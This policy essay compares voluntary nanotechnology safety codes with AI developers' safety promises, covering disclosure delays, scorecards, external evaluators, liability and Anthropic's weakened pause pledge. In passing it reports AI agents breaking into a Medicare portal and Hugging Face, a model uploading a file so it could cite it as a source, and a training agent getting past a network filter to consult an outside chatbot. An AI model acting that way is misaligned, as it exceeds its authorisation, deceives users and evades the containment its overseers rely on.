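OpenAI then chose to wait another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

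The Australian government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September.

The public had to wait longer still. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced it himself, and the press had reported it by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The government therefore knew about the breach for nearly two weeks before the public did. In the NMSP, companies asked for secrecy, but here a public agency wanted it as well.

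### A timetable with an exception

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case. Safety staff then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish the case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI set no fixed timetable for complex cases.

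The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been one of the complex cases. The Medicare breach, which also affected a third party, would presumably have been another. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of such cases as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But the firm deadlines cover only the milder incidents, not those that harm outsiders.

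With the framework, OpenAI released six reports, none of which appeared to mention Australia. In one, a model that could not find a source it needed during a test uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025, 11 months before the public heard of it. OpenAI said it had observed all six behaviours in the previous six months, so it may have discovered this one long after it happened. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the incident and how much passed after.

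Outsiders also cannot tell how common such behaviour is. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six reports as evidence of how often it occurs. EPA had the same difficulty with the NMSP because it could not count what companies had left out of their submissions.

OpenAI still deserves some credit for promising to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. But it acted under pressure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI announced its plan for the framework after new press coverage of its agents misbehaving online. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot were also slow, reporting similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express.

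### When is secrecy justified?

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A nanomaterial's coating or an AI model's training methods may give a company its advantage over competitors. If a developer tests whether its model can help with biological weapons and publishes every question and answer, it might give that help to anyone who reads them. A company that announces a security flaw before anyone has fixed it invites people to exploit it.

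But these reasons justify secrecy only towards particular people. Security was a reason to keep the Medicare flaw from the public until Services Australia had dealt with it, but not to keep it from Services Australia, the one body that could take the portal offline. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it. A developer that can't safely publish its biological tests could still show them to a government laboratory.

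Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model. The Seoul commitments' exception for commercial secrets lets the developer decide what qualifies, and an outsider would need to see the withheld information to dispute that decision.

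OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. If those reports are confidential, officials could become much better informed while the public still relies on system cards and the press.

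## Did anyone check whether companies kept their word?

Hardly anyone checked whether nanotechnology companies kept their word. In their 2012 review, Abbott and two colleagues found no significant monitoring in any of the eleven mechanisms. They worked mainly from programme documents, published research and conference talks, and did not inspect factories or company records. Many firms may have done exactly what the codes asked, but outsiders had no way to tell.

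### Five tasks, mostly unfinished

The review divided regulation into five tasks and asked how far the mechanisms had got with each:

- Putting the issue on the agenda: all eleven had done this, or related groundwork such as agreeing on terms.
- Agreeing on standards of behaviour: several had, but EPA's NMSP only collected information, and the OECD worked mostly on preliminary matters such as test methods.
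- Helping companies put the standards into practice: a few made modest efforts. DuPont and Environmental Defense ran training sessions on their Nano Risk Framework, and the European Commission added a self-assessment tool after learning that few people knew about its code.
- Monitoring compliance: none made significant provision for it.
- Enforcing the standards, or at least rewarding compliance: none offered significant incentives.

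Abbott and colleagues also judged the standards by their scope (the issues and organisations they covered) and their depth (how much change they required). Depth was the more serious problem. The European code said research should be "safe, ethical and contribute to sustainable development", which almost any laboratory would probably have claimed of its work. When a standard requires so little, compliance can be high without reducing the risk, so even careful inspections would have revealed little.

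The Nano Risk Framework was more precise, with steps that a manager could follow and a model document that outsiders could read. Like other management systems, though, it let each company decide how much safety was enough. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness, because developers set their own capability thresholds. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its procedure without checking whether the thresholds were sensible.

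A voluntary scheme can put some pressure on companies without inspectors. Abbott and colleagues point to the United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme that critics also fault for vague principles and a lack of monitoring. The Compact at least names companies that fail to submit progress reports. METR, which has no official role in the Seoul AI commitments, similarly lists signatories without a safety framework.

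### A code that nobody could fail

The Responsible NanoCode's promises were too general to check. Its seven principles covered matters such as board accountability, worker safety and openness. Under a typical one, each organisation was to "ensure high standards of occupational health and safety". Companies were supposed to "comply or explain", usually in their annual or social reports, but the code set no performance levels and gave no guidance on definitions or measurement. Collinson, Alarcon and colleagues (2010), several of whom worked for organisations that had founded the code, wrote in *The Responsible NanoCode* that the code was never intended to be an auditable standard.

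The Royal Academy of Engineering raised the problem of checking compliance while the code was still a draft. Its consultation response, *The Responsible Nano Code* (2007), reported that one Fellow called the principles "Motherhood and apple pie", since few people would object to them. The Academy said there had to be a way to judge whether a company adhered to the code, and some disadvantage for a company that didn't. It also pointed out that the draft made nobody responsible for auditing, and suggested using independent safety auditors.

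In May 2008 the code's working group announced a benchmarking framework for independent assessments of how organisations were doing, according to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology accountability* (2008). Cranfield University then ran a pilot, which Collinson and colleagues describe in the full version of their article in Labmate Online. Researchers used a questionnaire to interview people at companies and universities, and looked for evidence that these organisations followed each principle. Collinson and colleagues call the pilot limited in scope and give no results for individual companies. They quote one participant who said the exercise had helped the firm focus on best practice. The pilot also aimed to encourage more businesses to adopt the code, which is awkward to combine with looking for failures.

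A House of Lords committee had by then recommended that the British government make sure voluntary codes were effectively monitored. But in December 2010 the Institute of Technology Assessment (2010), part of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, reported that nobody was monitoring the NanoCode, so nobody knew how many companies had adopted it or what they had done to implement it. Forumnano, an industry alliance, had made commitment to the code a condition of its "nano inside" quality seal, which one product had received.

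A lack of money was part of the problem. The code's sponsors refused contributions from anyone involved in commercial nanotechnology, to avoid conflicts of interest. Public and charitable funding then fell during the recession, and Abbott and colleagues found that the project had languished.

### A certificate with one known customer

CENARIOS was much closer to a real audit. A company had to assess the risks of its products and processes, watch for new scientific and legal developments, and prepare for a crisis. The testing firm TÜV SÜD then examined the system and issued a certificate, which the company had to renew. The Austrian institute compared the effort to certification under ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management, and called the process complicated and tedious.

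In September 2007, TÜV SÜD presented Bühler Partec, a maker of nanoparticle formulations, with a certificate for its nano risk management system, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Bühler Partec’s nano risk management system certified* (2007). *Näf guides first nanotech risk management certification*, Semiconductor Digest's profile of the firm's chairman, describes the certification as the first of its kind and reports that the standard had been developed for Bühler Partec.

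A year later, TÜV SÜD published the standard for others to use. Nanowerk's *CENARIOS on track to become global nanotechnology safety standard* (2008) carried the promoters' announcement, in which Bühler Partec's managing director said he "rests much more easily" with the system in place. Abbott and colleagues found no public developments after that. The Austrian institute wrote in 2010 that only one company had begun the certification process. The Dutch public health institute still listed CENARIOS as an available tool in 2017 (RIVM, 2017), but that is not evidence that anyone was using it.

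The promoters had argued that a certificate would show customers and authorities that a company took care, and might reduce its liability. Demand might also have come from Switzerland's six largest retailers, which had adopted a code requiring suppliers to give evidence of reliable risk management. The Austrian institute thought the retailers' market power made the code a strong measure. But a supplier could presumably satisfy the retailers with other evidence. No law required the certificate, and companies without one could sell the same products.

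CENARIOS complicates the claim that none of the eleven mechanisms monitored companies, because an outside auditor examined at least one company under it. Still, one audit is hardly significant monitoring of an industry. Companies could fail the CENARIOS test, but they had little reason to take it. The NanoCode's principles were too vague for any company to break. For checks to work, a code's promises must be specific enough to break, and companies must have a reason to submit to the checks.

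### AI companies' accounts of themselves

Four kinds of check now apply, or may soon apply, to AI commitments. The weakest is a company's own report. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues list eight signatories that have published something about how they are meeting their promises. They single out Anthropic's web page as a good model because it matches each commitment to the company's actions, though they do not say those actions are sufficient.

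Other companies claimed more than they had shown. Meta counted its public reports on its models as fulfilling the commitment to share information with other companies and governments, although public reporting was a separate commitment. Salesforce took credit for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but did not specify that its reward programme covered AI systems. Anyone can spot these problems by comparing the claims with the commitments, but a false claim about what goes on inside a company would be much harder to catch.

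### Scoring companies against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues then checked whether companies had kept their promises, in a paper for a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. By then sixteen companies had signed: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. For the red-teaming commitment, for example, they asked whether the company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered all the risks the White House had named.

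This produced 480 scores. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team then discussed the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. If two careful readers of the same documents disagree on a quarter of the scores, a company can easily find an interpretation that suits it.

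| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was just over 50%. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway, and the study can't distinguish that from the effect of the commitments.

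The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The highest average, 92%, was for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies made no models that produce either, so they passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

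Some of the other passes were easy as well. All sixteen companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic visibly had a channel for sharing non-public information with the government. Every company also reported what its models could do, which helps advertise them.

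A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with the promise, so a pass does not prove good conduct. Meta received a passing score for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

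Their main recommendation is that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The 2023 commitments were not designed for such a check. The White House also changed their scope between rounds. The July version covered models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A checker would need to know when a company signed to work out which models its promises covered.

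### Grades from a panel of experts

The other well-known scorecard, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers much more than promises. Twice a year, an independent panel grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies and offset the commercial incentive to neglect safety.

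In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, none of the nine companies scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the top three were Anthropic with 2.66, OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, on a scale where an A is 4. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

The top three had all scored lower a year earlier, when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave them 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 reviewers, all three and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Meta had also risen from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth. A company can weaken one of its most important promises and still improve its grade, because the grade also depends on many other things. Small changes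 between editions are weak evidence, since the graders use judgement and the set of companies has changed.

The reviewers could spot the weaker promises because companies had published both the old and new versions. Someone who read only the latest policy might find that a company had fully kept its promise, without realizing that the promise used to require more.

### What public scoring can't see

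The grades depend on public material and on what companies choose to tell the institute. Fortune (2025) reports that only five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition. The White House study relied entirely on companies' own publications. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish, so the scores depend on what companies document as well as what they do.

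Security is especially hard to score in this way, because a company that protects its model weights well and sensibly keeps the details private can look the same as one that barely protects them. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it. But at least one company met each of their three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

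Scorers also can't take account of events that nobody has reported. The summer 2026 index, for instance, came out before OpenAI itself knew of the Medicare breach. Scorers can't see unpublished test results, models that a company uses only internally, or the discussion that led to a release, although a promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on all of these.

### Testing a model before its release

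Outside testing before release partly solves this problem, because testers can run the model themselves instead of trusting the developer's results. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly and assess the risks. Of the sixteen White House signatories, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with such an arrangement.

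But test results alone can't show whether the developer kept its promises. The testers would also need to know which safeguards it added, whether these worked, and what its managers knew when they approved the release. Testers who see only an early version can't be sure their results apply to the public one. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can also limit their time and access.

Under CENARIOS, TÜV SÜD certified a company's system for managing risk, but the certificate did not establish that any particular nanoparticle was harmless. A thorough check on an AI developer would need to cover both its products and its risk management.

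### What it would take to check one promise

The most important Seoul promise is that a company will not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep severe risks below the thresholds it has set. To check whether a company kept this promise when it released a model, someone would have to establish four things.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company set the threshold before it tested the model? | Dated versions of its safety framework | Anyone, if the company keeps old versions public |
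| Did the model cross the threshold? | Full test results for the version it released | The company, and outside testers with enough access |
| Did the safeguards bring the risk back down? | Results from people who tried to defeat them | The company, and outside testers with enough access |
| Why did managers approve the release? | Internal recommendations, minutes and the final sign-off | People inside the company |

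It would be easier to prove that a company broke the promise than that it kept it. A single set of documents could prove a breach if it showed that the model had crossed the threshold, that safety staff considered the safeguards inadequate, and that managers released it anyway. A company that has never held back a model may never have built one that dangerous, or it may have ignored the promise. Even a cancelled release proves little by itself, because companies also drop products that cost too much or don't work well. Convincing evidence would have to show that the company stopped because the risk was above its threshold.

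A company can also keep its promise without becoming any safer. It can raise the threshold after seeing the test results, although an outsider could at least see when it did so. It can also decide that its safeguards are good enough, and that judgement may never become public. If OpenAI's chief executive used his power to accept the remaining risk, a checker would find no breach of the framework, however large that risk was.

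The promise not to *develop* a dangerous model is even harder to check. The public may not know the model exists, and the evidence would be in training records and in tests that staff ran during development.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside the company could in principle see all of this evidence. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers accept embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

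By 7 October the pledges were less than four weeks old, too new to judge by results. The main development since then is that six technology companies agreed to a voluntary White House accord that also provides for an external auditor.

Whether embedded evaluators count as third-party verification will depend on the terms they work under. They would need to see the test results and the internal recommendation on a release before the decision is made. They would also need permission to tell someone outside the company when they disagree with the company. If a developer can dismiss its evaluators at will, or a confidentiality agreement stops them from reporting a broken promise, they may know the answer to every question in the table but be unable to share it.

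Evaluators also need funding. The NanoCode's sponsors turned down industry money and ran short of funds. The GoodNanoGuide, an online guide to handling nanomaterials safely at work, accepted industry money, and its director told the 2011 conference that this had reduced its credibility with some of the people it wanted to reach. An evaluator funded by Anthropic or OpenAI would face the same doubts unless the money passed through a body the company did not control.

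## What holds a company to a voluntary commitment?

Abbott and colleagues found that none of the eleven nanotechnology mechanisms gave companies a strong incentive to comply. Lawyers who studied these programmes therefore looked for outside pressure from courts, insurers, customers and the threat of regulation. Much of this work comes from one group at Arizona State University, particularly Gary Marchant, who wrote first about nanotechnology and later about AI.

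### Lawsuits and insurance

In *‘Soft Law’ Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, Marchant (2014) was disappointed by how few companies had joined the voluntary programmes. He suggested that liability and insurance could persuade more to join.

If a worker sues a manufacturer, claiming that its nanotubes damaged her lungs, the court has to decide whether the manufacturer took reasonable precautions. If no regulation specifies them, jurors may look at what other companies were doing at the time. A manufacturer that had followed the Nano Risk Framework could tell them it had done its best with what it knew, but one that had ignored the framework while its competitors used it would have a weaker defense. Marchant, in *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, a summary for his law school's blog, adds that jurors judge with hindsight, so precautions that seemed adequate when the company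 chose them may look inadequate once someone is ill.

A lawsuit may be decades away, but an insurer can ask a company questions now. If the company has no risk management programme, the insurer could refuse to cover it or charge it more.

Insurers took an interest in nanotechnology. *AI Insurance* (Tournas and Bowman, 2021) describes reports by Munich Re in 2002, Swiss Re in 2004 and Lloyd's of London in 2007 and 2009, largely about the danger of mass lawsuits like those over asbestos. In 2010, Lexington Insurance launched NanoShield, a policy for companies whose main business was making nanomaterials. By 2021 it had apparently stopped offering the policy, and Tournas and Bowman knew of no public reports of significant claims for harm to health. They suggest such cover may have been unnecessary.

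The lack of lawsuits is a problem for Marchant's argument, since in 2014 he thought litigation "highly likely". He later wrote that some insurers had made risk programmes a condition of covering nanotechnology companies, so insurers did put some pressure on companies. But without lawsuits that pressure was probably weak, and there is no sign that it increased participation much. Lawsuits may still come, because any harm could take decades to appear, as asbestos diseases did.

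Liability could work faster for AI than for nanomaterials. Hugging Face and Services Australia each learned within three months whose agents had broken into their systems, whereas a sick worker might never find out which nanomaterial was responsible, if any was. But liability is a poor deterrent for the most severe risks, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the developer's assets and all the insurance it could buy, and the courts might no longer be functioning.

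### Who could enforce an AI promise?

In 2019, Marchant listed people and organisations that could enforce AI soft law indirectly:

- a company's board could set up a committee to make sure the company follows the codes it has adopted;
- business partners could refuse to deal with a company that lacks a certificate;
- insurers could require a risk management programme;
- research funders and journals could insist that researchers follow a code;
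- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it, because the agency has power over deceptive business practices;
- courts could treat a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Some of the pressures that hold people to voluntary commitments work much better on university researchers than on a company like OpenAI. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards. A scientist's career depends on those journals, but an AI developer can publish a system card on its own website and doesn't need a research grant to train its next model.

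Boards and customers have more influence over a developer, but they also want it to make money. Marchant acknowledges this problem in the Carnegie Council article. Companies follow guidelines more readily when they gain from doing so, for instance because their products then work with everyone else's, but AI guidelines may ask them to give up profits.

The FTC doesn't have that conflict. On 30 September 2026, one of its officials confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. It's not yet clear whether the agency will treat a broken safety promise as deception. If it does, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them or word them vaguely, since a developer can't be accused of breaking a promise it never made. Lawyers who read a safety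 framework as possible evidence in a lawsuit would probably also push for fewer or vaguer promises.

### What 634 programmes contained

Gutierrez and colleagues looked for lessons for AI by asking what had helped organisations put soft law into practice in four older fields: environmental technology, nanotechnology, information and communication technology, and the life sciences. According to ASU News, this comparison completed the first of the project's three stages, and the second turned to existing soft law for AI.

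That second stage produced a database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, reports that about 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019 and that governments had created more than a third. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

Gutierrez and Marchant sorted the mechanisms in two ways. They asked whether a mechanism used the organisation's own resources or those of a third party, and whether it was a "lever", meaning an action or tool, or a "role", meaning a person or group with responsibility for using the tools. This gives four categories:

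| | Inside the organisation | Outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, internal procedures, a budget | Third-party verification, pressure on suppliers |
| Roles | A champion for the issue, a dedicated unit, an internal committee, commitment from top managers | An outside committee that advises or supervises |

By this classification, most of the measures in AI companies' safety frameworks are internal. For example, OpenAI's safety group is internal, and so is the chief executive who can overrule it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would belong in the right-hand column if they are independent.

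The 30% figure is a generous measure of enforcement because it counts any programme that mentions staff training, whether or not anyone attended. But some programmes may have had mechanisms they did not publish. The database ends four years before the White House commitments, so we can't use it to judge whether the newer AI promises are better designed.

The types of programme explain part of the result. More than half were recommendations or strategies and another quarter were statements of principle, according to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's account on the OECD's AI website. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, and only 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans. Tournas and Bowman point out that insurance did not appear at all.

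The project's answer was to design the incentives at the same time as the rules. *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023) develops the idea. In the OECD account, an incentive is a reason to comply, while a mechanism is a way of complying or of demonstrating compliance. A company might comply to avoid stricter law, as video game publishers did when they created an age-rating system. It might also comply to get something that depends on compliance, such as insurance, or to protect its reputation, especially if an outsider certifies or ranks companies.

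This advice is sensible, but it leaves open who will supply the incentives. An insurer has to decide that checking a safety framework is worthwhile, and a government has to make a threat that companies believe. According to the OECD account, nobody yet knows which combination works best.

### What Italian nanotechnology firms said

For *Changing me softly*, Arnaldi asked people in the nanotechnology business what made companies comply with voluntary rules. He studied ECSIN, a laboratory near Venice that tested nanomaterials for toxicity and helped small and medium-sized firms use them safely. Between February and May 2014, he and a colleague interviewed four of its researchers, one researcher at a sister facility, and people at two companies that worked with it.

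The interviewees were generally sceptical of the European Commission's code of conduct. One researcher dismissed it as "just blah blah", and a certification company called it irrelevant to firms. The interviewees preferred checklists, protocols and technical standards, which specified what a firm should do and gave it some way to measure its improvement.

Cost was a serious obstacle. Many materials had no standard tests, so the laboratory had to design a study for each request, and firms often turned the study down as too expensive. Companies that did pay wanted a better product, protection against a scandal, or something to show their customers. The researchers thought only a minority of firms believed in managing nanomaterials responsibly for its own sake.

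The researchers thought that reluctant firms would comply only if the law made them. But one said that guidelines from a body attached to a government ministry were formally voluntary but informally mandatory, for businesses as well as scientists.

Seven interviews centred on one laboratory can't establish how Italian firms behaved, and Arnaldi is clear that he studied opinions about compliance rather than compliance itself. Some of the opinions were also self-interested. The interviewees praised third-party certification, but one of the two companies sold certification and the laboratory had developed standards with that company. Their remarks on cost and law are more persuasive because they amount to admitting that the laboratory's voluntary services were hard to sell.

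### The companies that offered to test carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are a more detailed example of the government power that can lie behind voluntary commitments. EPA classed them as new chemicals and could require a manufacturer to sign a consent order, a binding agreement that sets conditions on making the product. *EPA Issues Consent Order for Multiwalled Carbon Nanotubes* (Bergeson, 2008) describes an order that required the manufacturer to send EPA a one-gram sample and run a 90-day inhalation study in rats. By 2011, the 90-day rat study was the health test that EPA's consent orders mostly required, according to an EPA presentation (2011).

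Twelve companies announced on 15 March 2010 that they had formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon. InterNano, a nanotechnology information service, lists three goals. The members wanted EPA to accept tests of a few representative materials as fulfilling their consent orders. They also wanted to be able to modify their products, within reason, without restarting the tests, and to give EPA their views on any wider testing or reporting rules it might issue.

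In April 2011, the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon proposed an agreement under which ten companies would sponsor tests of three kinds of nanotube and of graphene, a form of carbon in very thin sheets. Independent laboratories approved by EPA would run the tests (NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon, 2011). The sponsors would report to EPA every 60 days and submit a final report within 120 days of the end of testing, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NanoSafety Consortium Submits Proposed Testing Agreement to EPA*. This arrangement is much closer to third-party verification than anything in the NanoCode.

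Sharing studies would also have saved the companies, most of them small or medium-sized, a lot of money. New Haven Independent's *A Regulatory Sweet Spot?* reports that they had received quotes of $350,000 to $700,000 for each 90-day study. Ten separate studies would have cost $3.5 million to $7 million. Four shared studies would have cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million, or $140,000 to $280,000 per company if all ten had split the bill equally.

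The consortium's lawyer, John Monica, denied that the threat of new regulation had prompted the proposal, although EPA was then working on three sets of rules for nanomaterials. In Buckley (2011), *Consortium proposes consent agreement to test four types of nano carbon*, he said that some members already had consent orders and that others, exempt while they did research, would need one once they wanted to sell. They would all have to do much the same expensive tests, he said, so it made sense to share them. He told the New Haven Independent that being good corporate citizens was also "a driving force".

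His denial is only partly convincing. A year earlier, one of the consortium's three goals had been to influence the rules EPA might issue, so its members were clearly thinking about them. But the existing orders are a sufficient explanation, because these companies already needed EPA's permission to sell their products, whether or not it issued new rules.

Comparing the ten sponsors with the four companies that volunteered for in-depth testing under the NMSP doesn't show that legal pressure more than doubled participation. All four volunteers also made carbon nanomaterials, so some of them may have been under the same pressure, and some companies may have belonged to both groups. Nobody knows how many others could have joined either group. The consortium had also only made a proposal. When the New Haven Independent wrote about the consortium, it had grown to 15 companies and was still waiting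 for formal negotiations with EPA to begin.

The pair does suggest that the cost of testing was not an absolute barrier. Small companies were willing to pay for a long animal study when they couldn't sell their product without it. The large chemical companies that had stayed out of in-depth testing could presumably have afforded it more easily.

The consortium's goals also show how companies respond to pressure. The companies offered EPA data, independent laboratories and a promise to publish the results. In return they asked for fewer tests and more freedom to change their products. The schedule would have let them start commercial production before the tests were finished, as long as the results arrived before production reached a limit negotiated with EPA. Whether this was a good bargain for the public depends on how well four materials could represent all the others.

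### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

An AI developer gives up the most when it promises to stop building more powerful models. In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

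In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. It said that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and argue to the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on Risk Reports and on published plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

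The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped loses influence over how the technology develops. Published plans and risk reports also give outsiders something to examine every year, while a promise to pause might never be tested. And if Anthropic had concluded that it would not keep the old promise, saying so in advance was better than breaking it in a crisis.

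Critics, including the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, saw the change as a retreat. The new condition also exempts companies in a close race, which are under the most pressure to cut corners, and applies only to a company that is well ahead, which can pause most easily. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would ever have to stop, and only if it agreed that it was in the lead.

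Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its safeguards depend on its rivals. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 warned more generally that the company's adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

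These clauses make the gaps in participation more serious, because a developer that never signed the Seoul commitments can give the signatories a reason to relax theirs. Nothing similar happened in nanotechnology. When another company ignored EPA, BASF had no reason to handle its own materials less carefully.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic stop work in 2026?

Six months after Anthropic's revision, both companies did stop some of their work. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that, following the Hugging Face attack, it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards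 for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days later.

Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

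OpenAI went further in late September, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* then reported that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

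Publicity is an obvious explanation for the pauses, but it may not account for the one in September. The August pauses followed a breach that had been in the news for weeks. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. But the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), citing OpenAI's report, attributes the pause to an agent in training that got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot on 20 September. If so, OpenAI was reacting to a failure of its own containment and might have paused without press attention.

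Fear of regulation is harder to assess. President Trump rejected new guardrails in September and vowed never to "stifle" AI, so the threat of a strict federal law was weak. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, though a company may want one federal law to avoid fifty state ones. Other parts of government posed a greater threat. The FTC was investigating, a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and California already required large developers to comply with their own published frameworks.

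Liability would also have been a good reason to stop, because after one break-in a company can hardly tell a court that it could not have foreseen the next. Companies seldom discuss such calculations in public, so their silence is weak evidence that liability played no part. Commercial reasons could also explain the shelved release, since few businesses would want to buy an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

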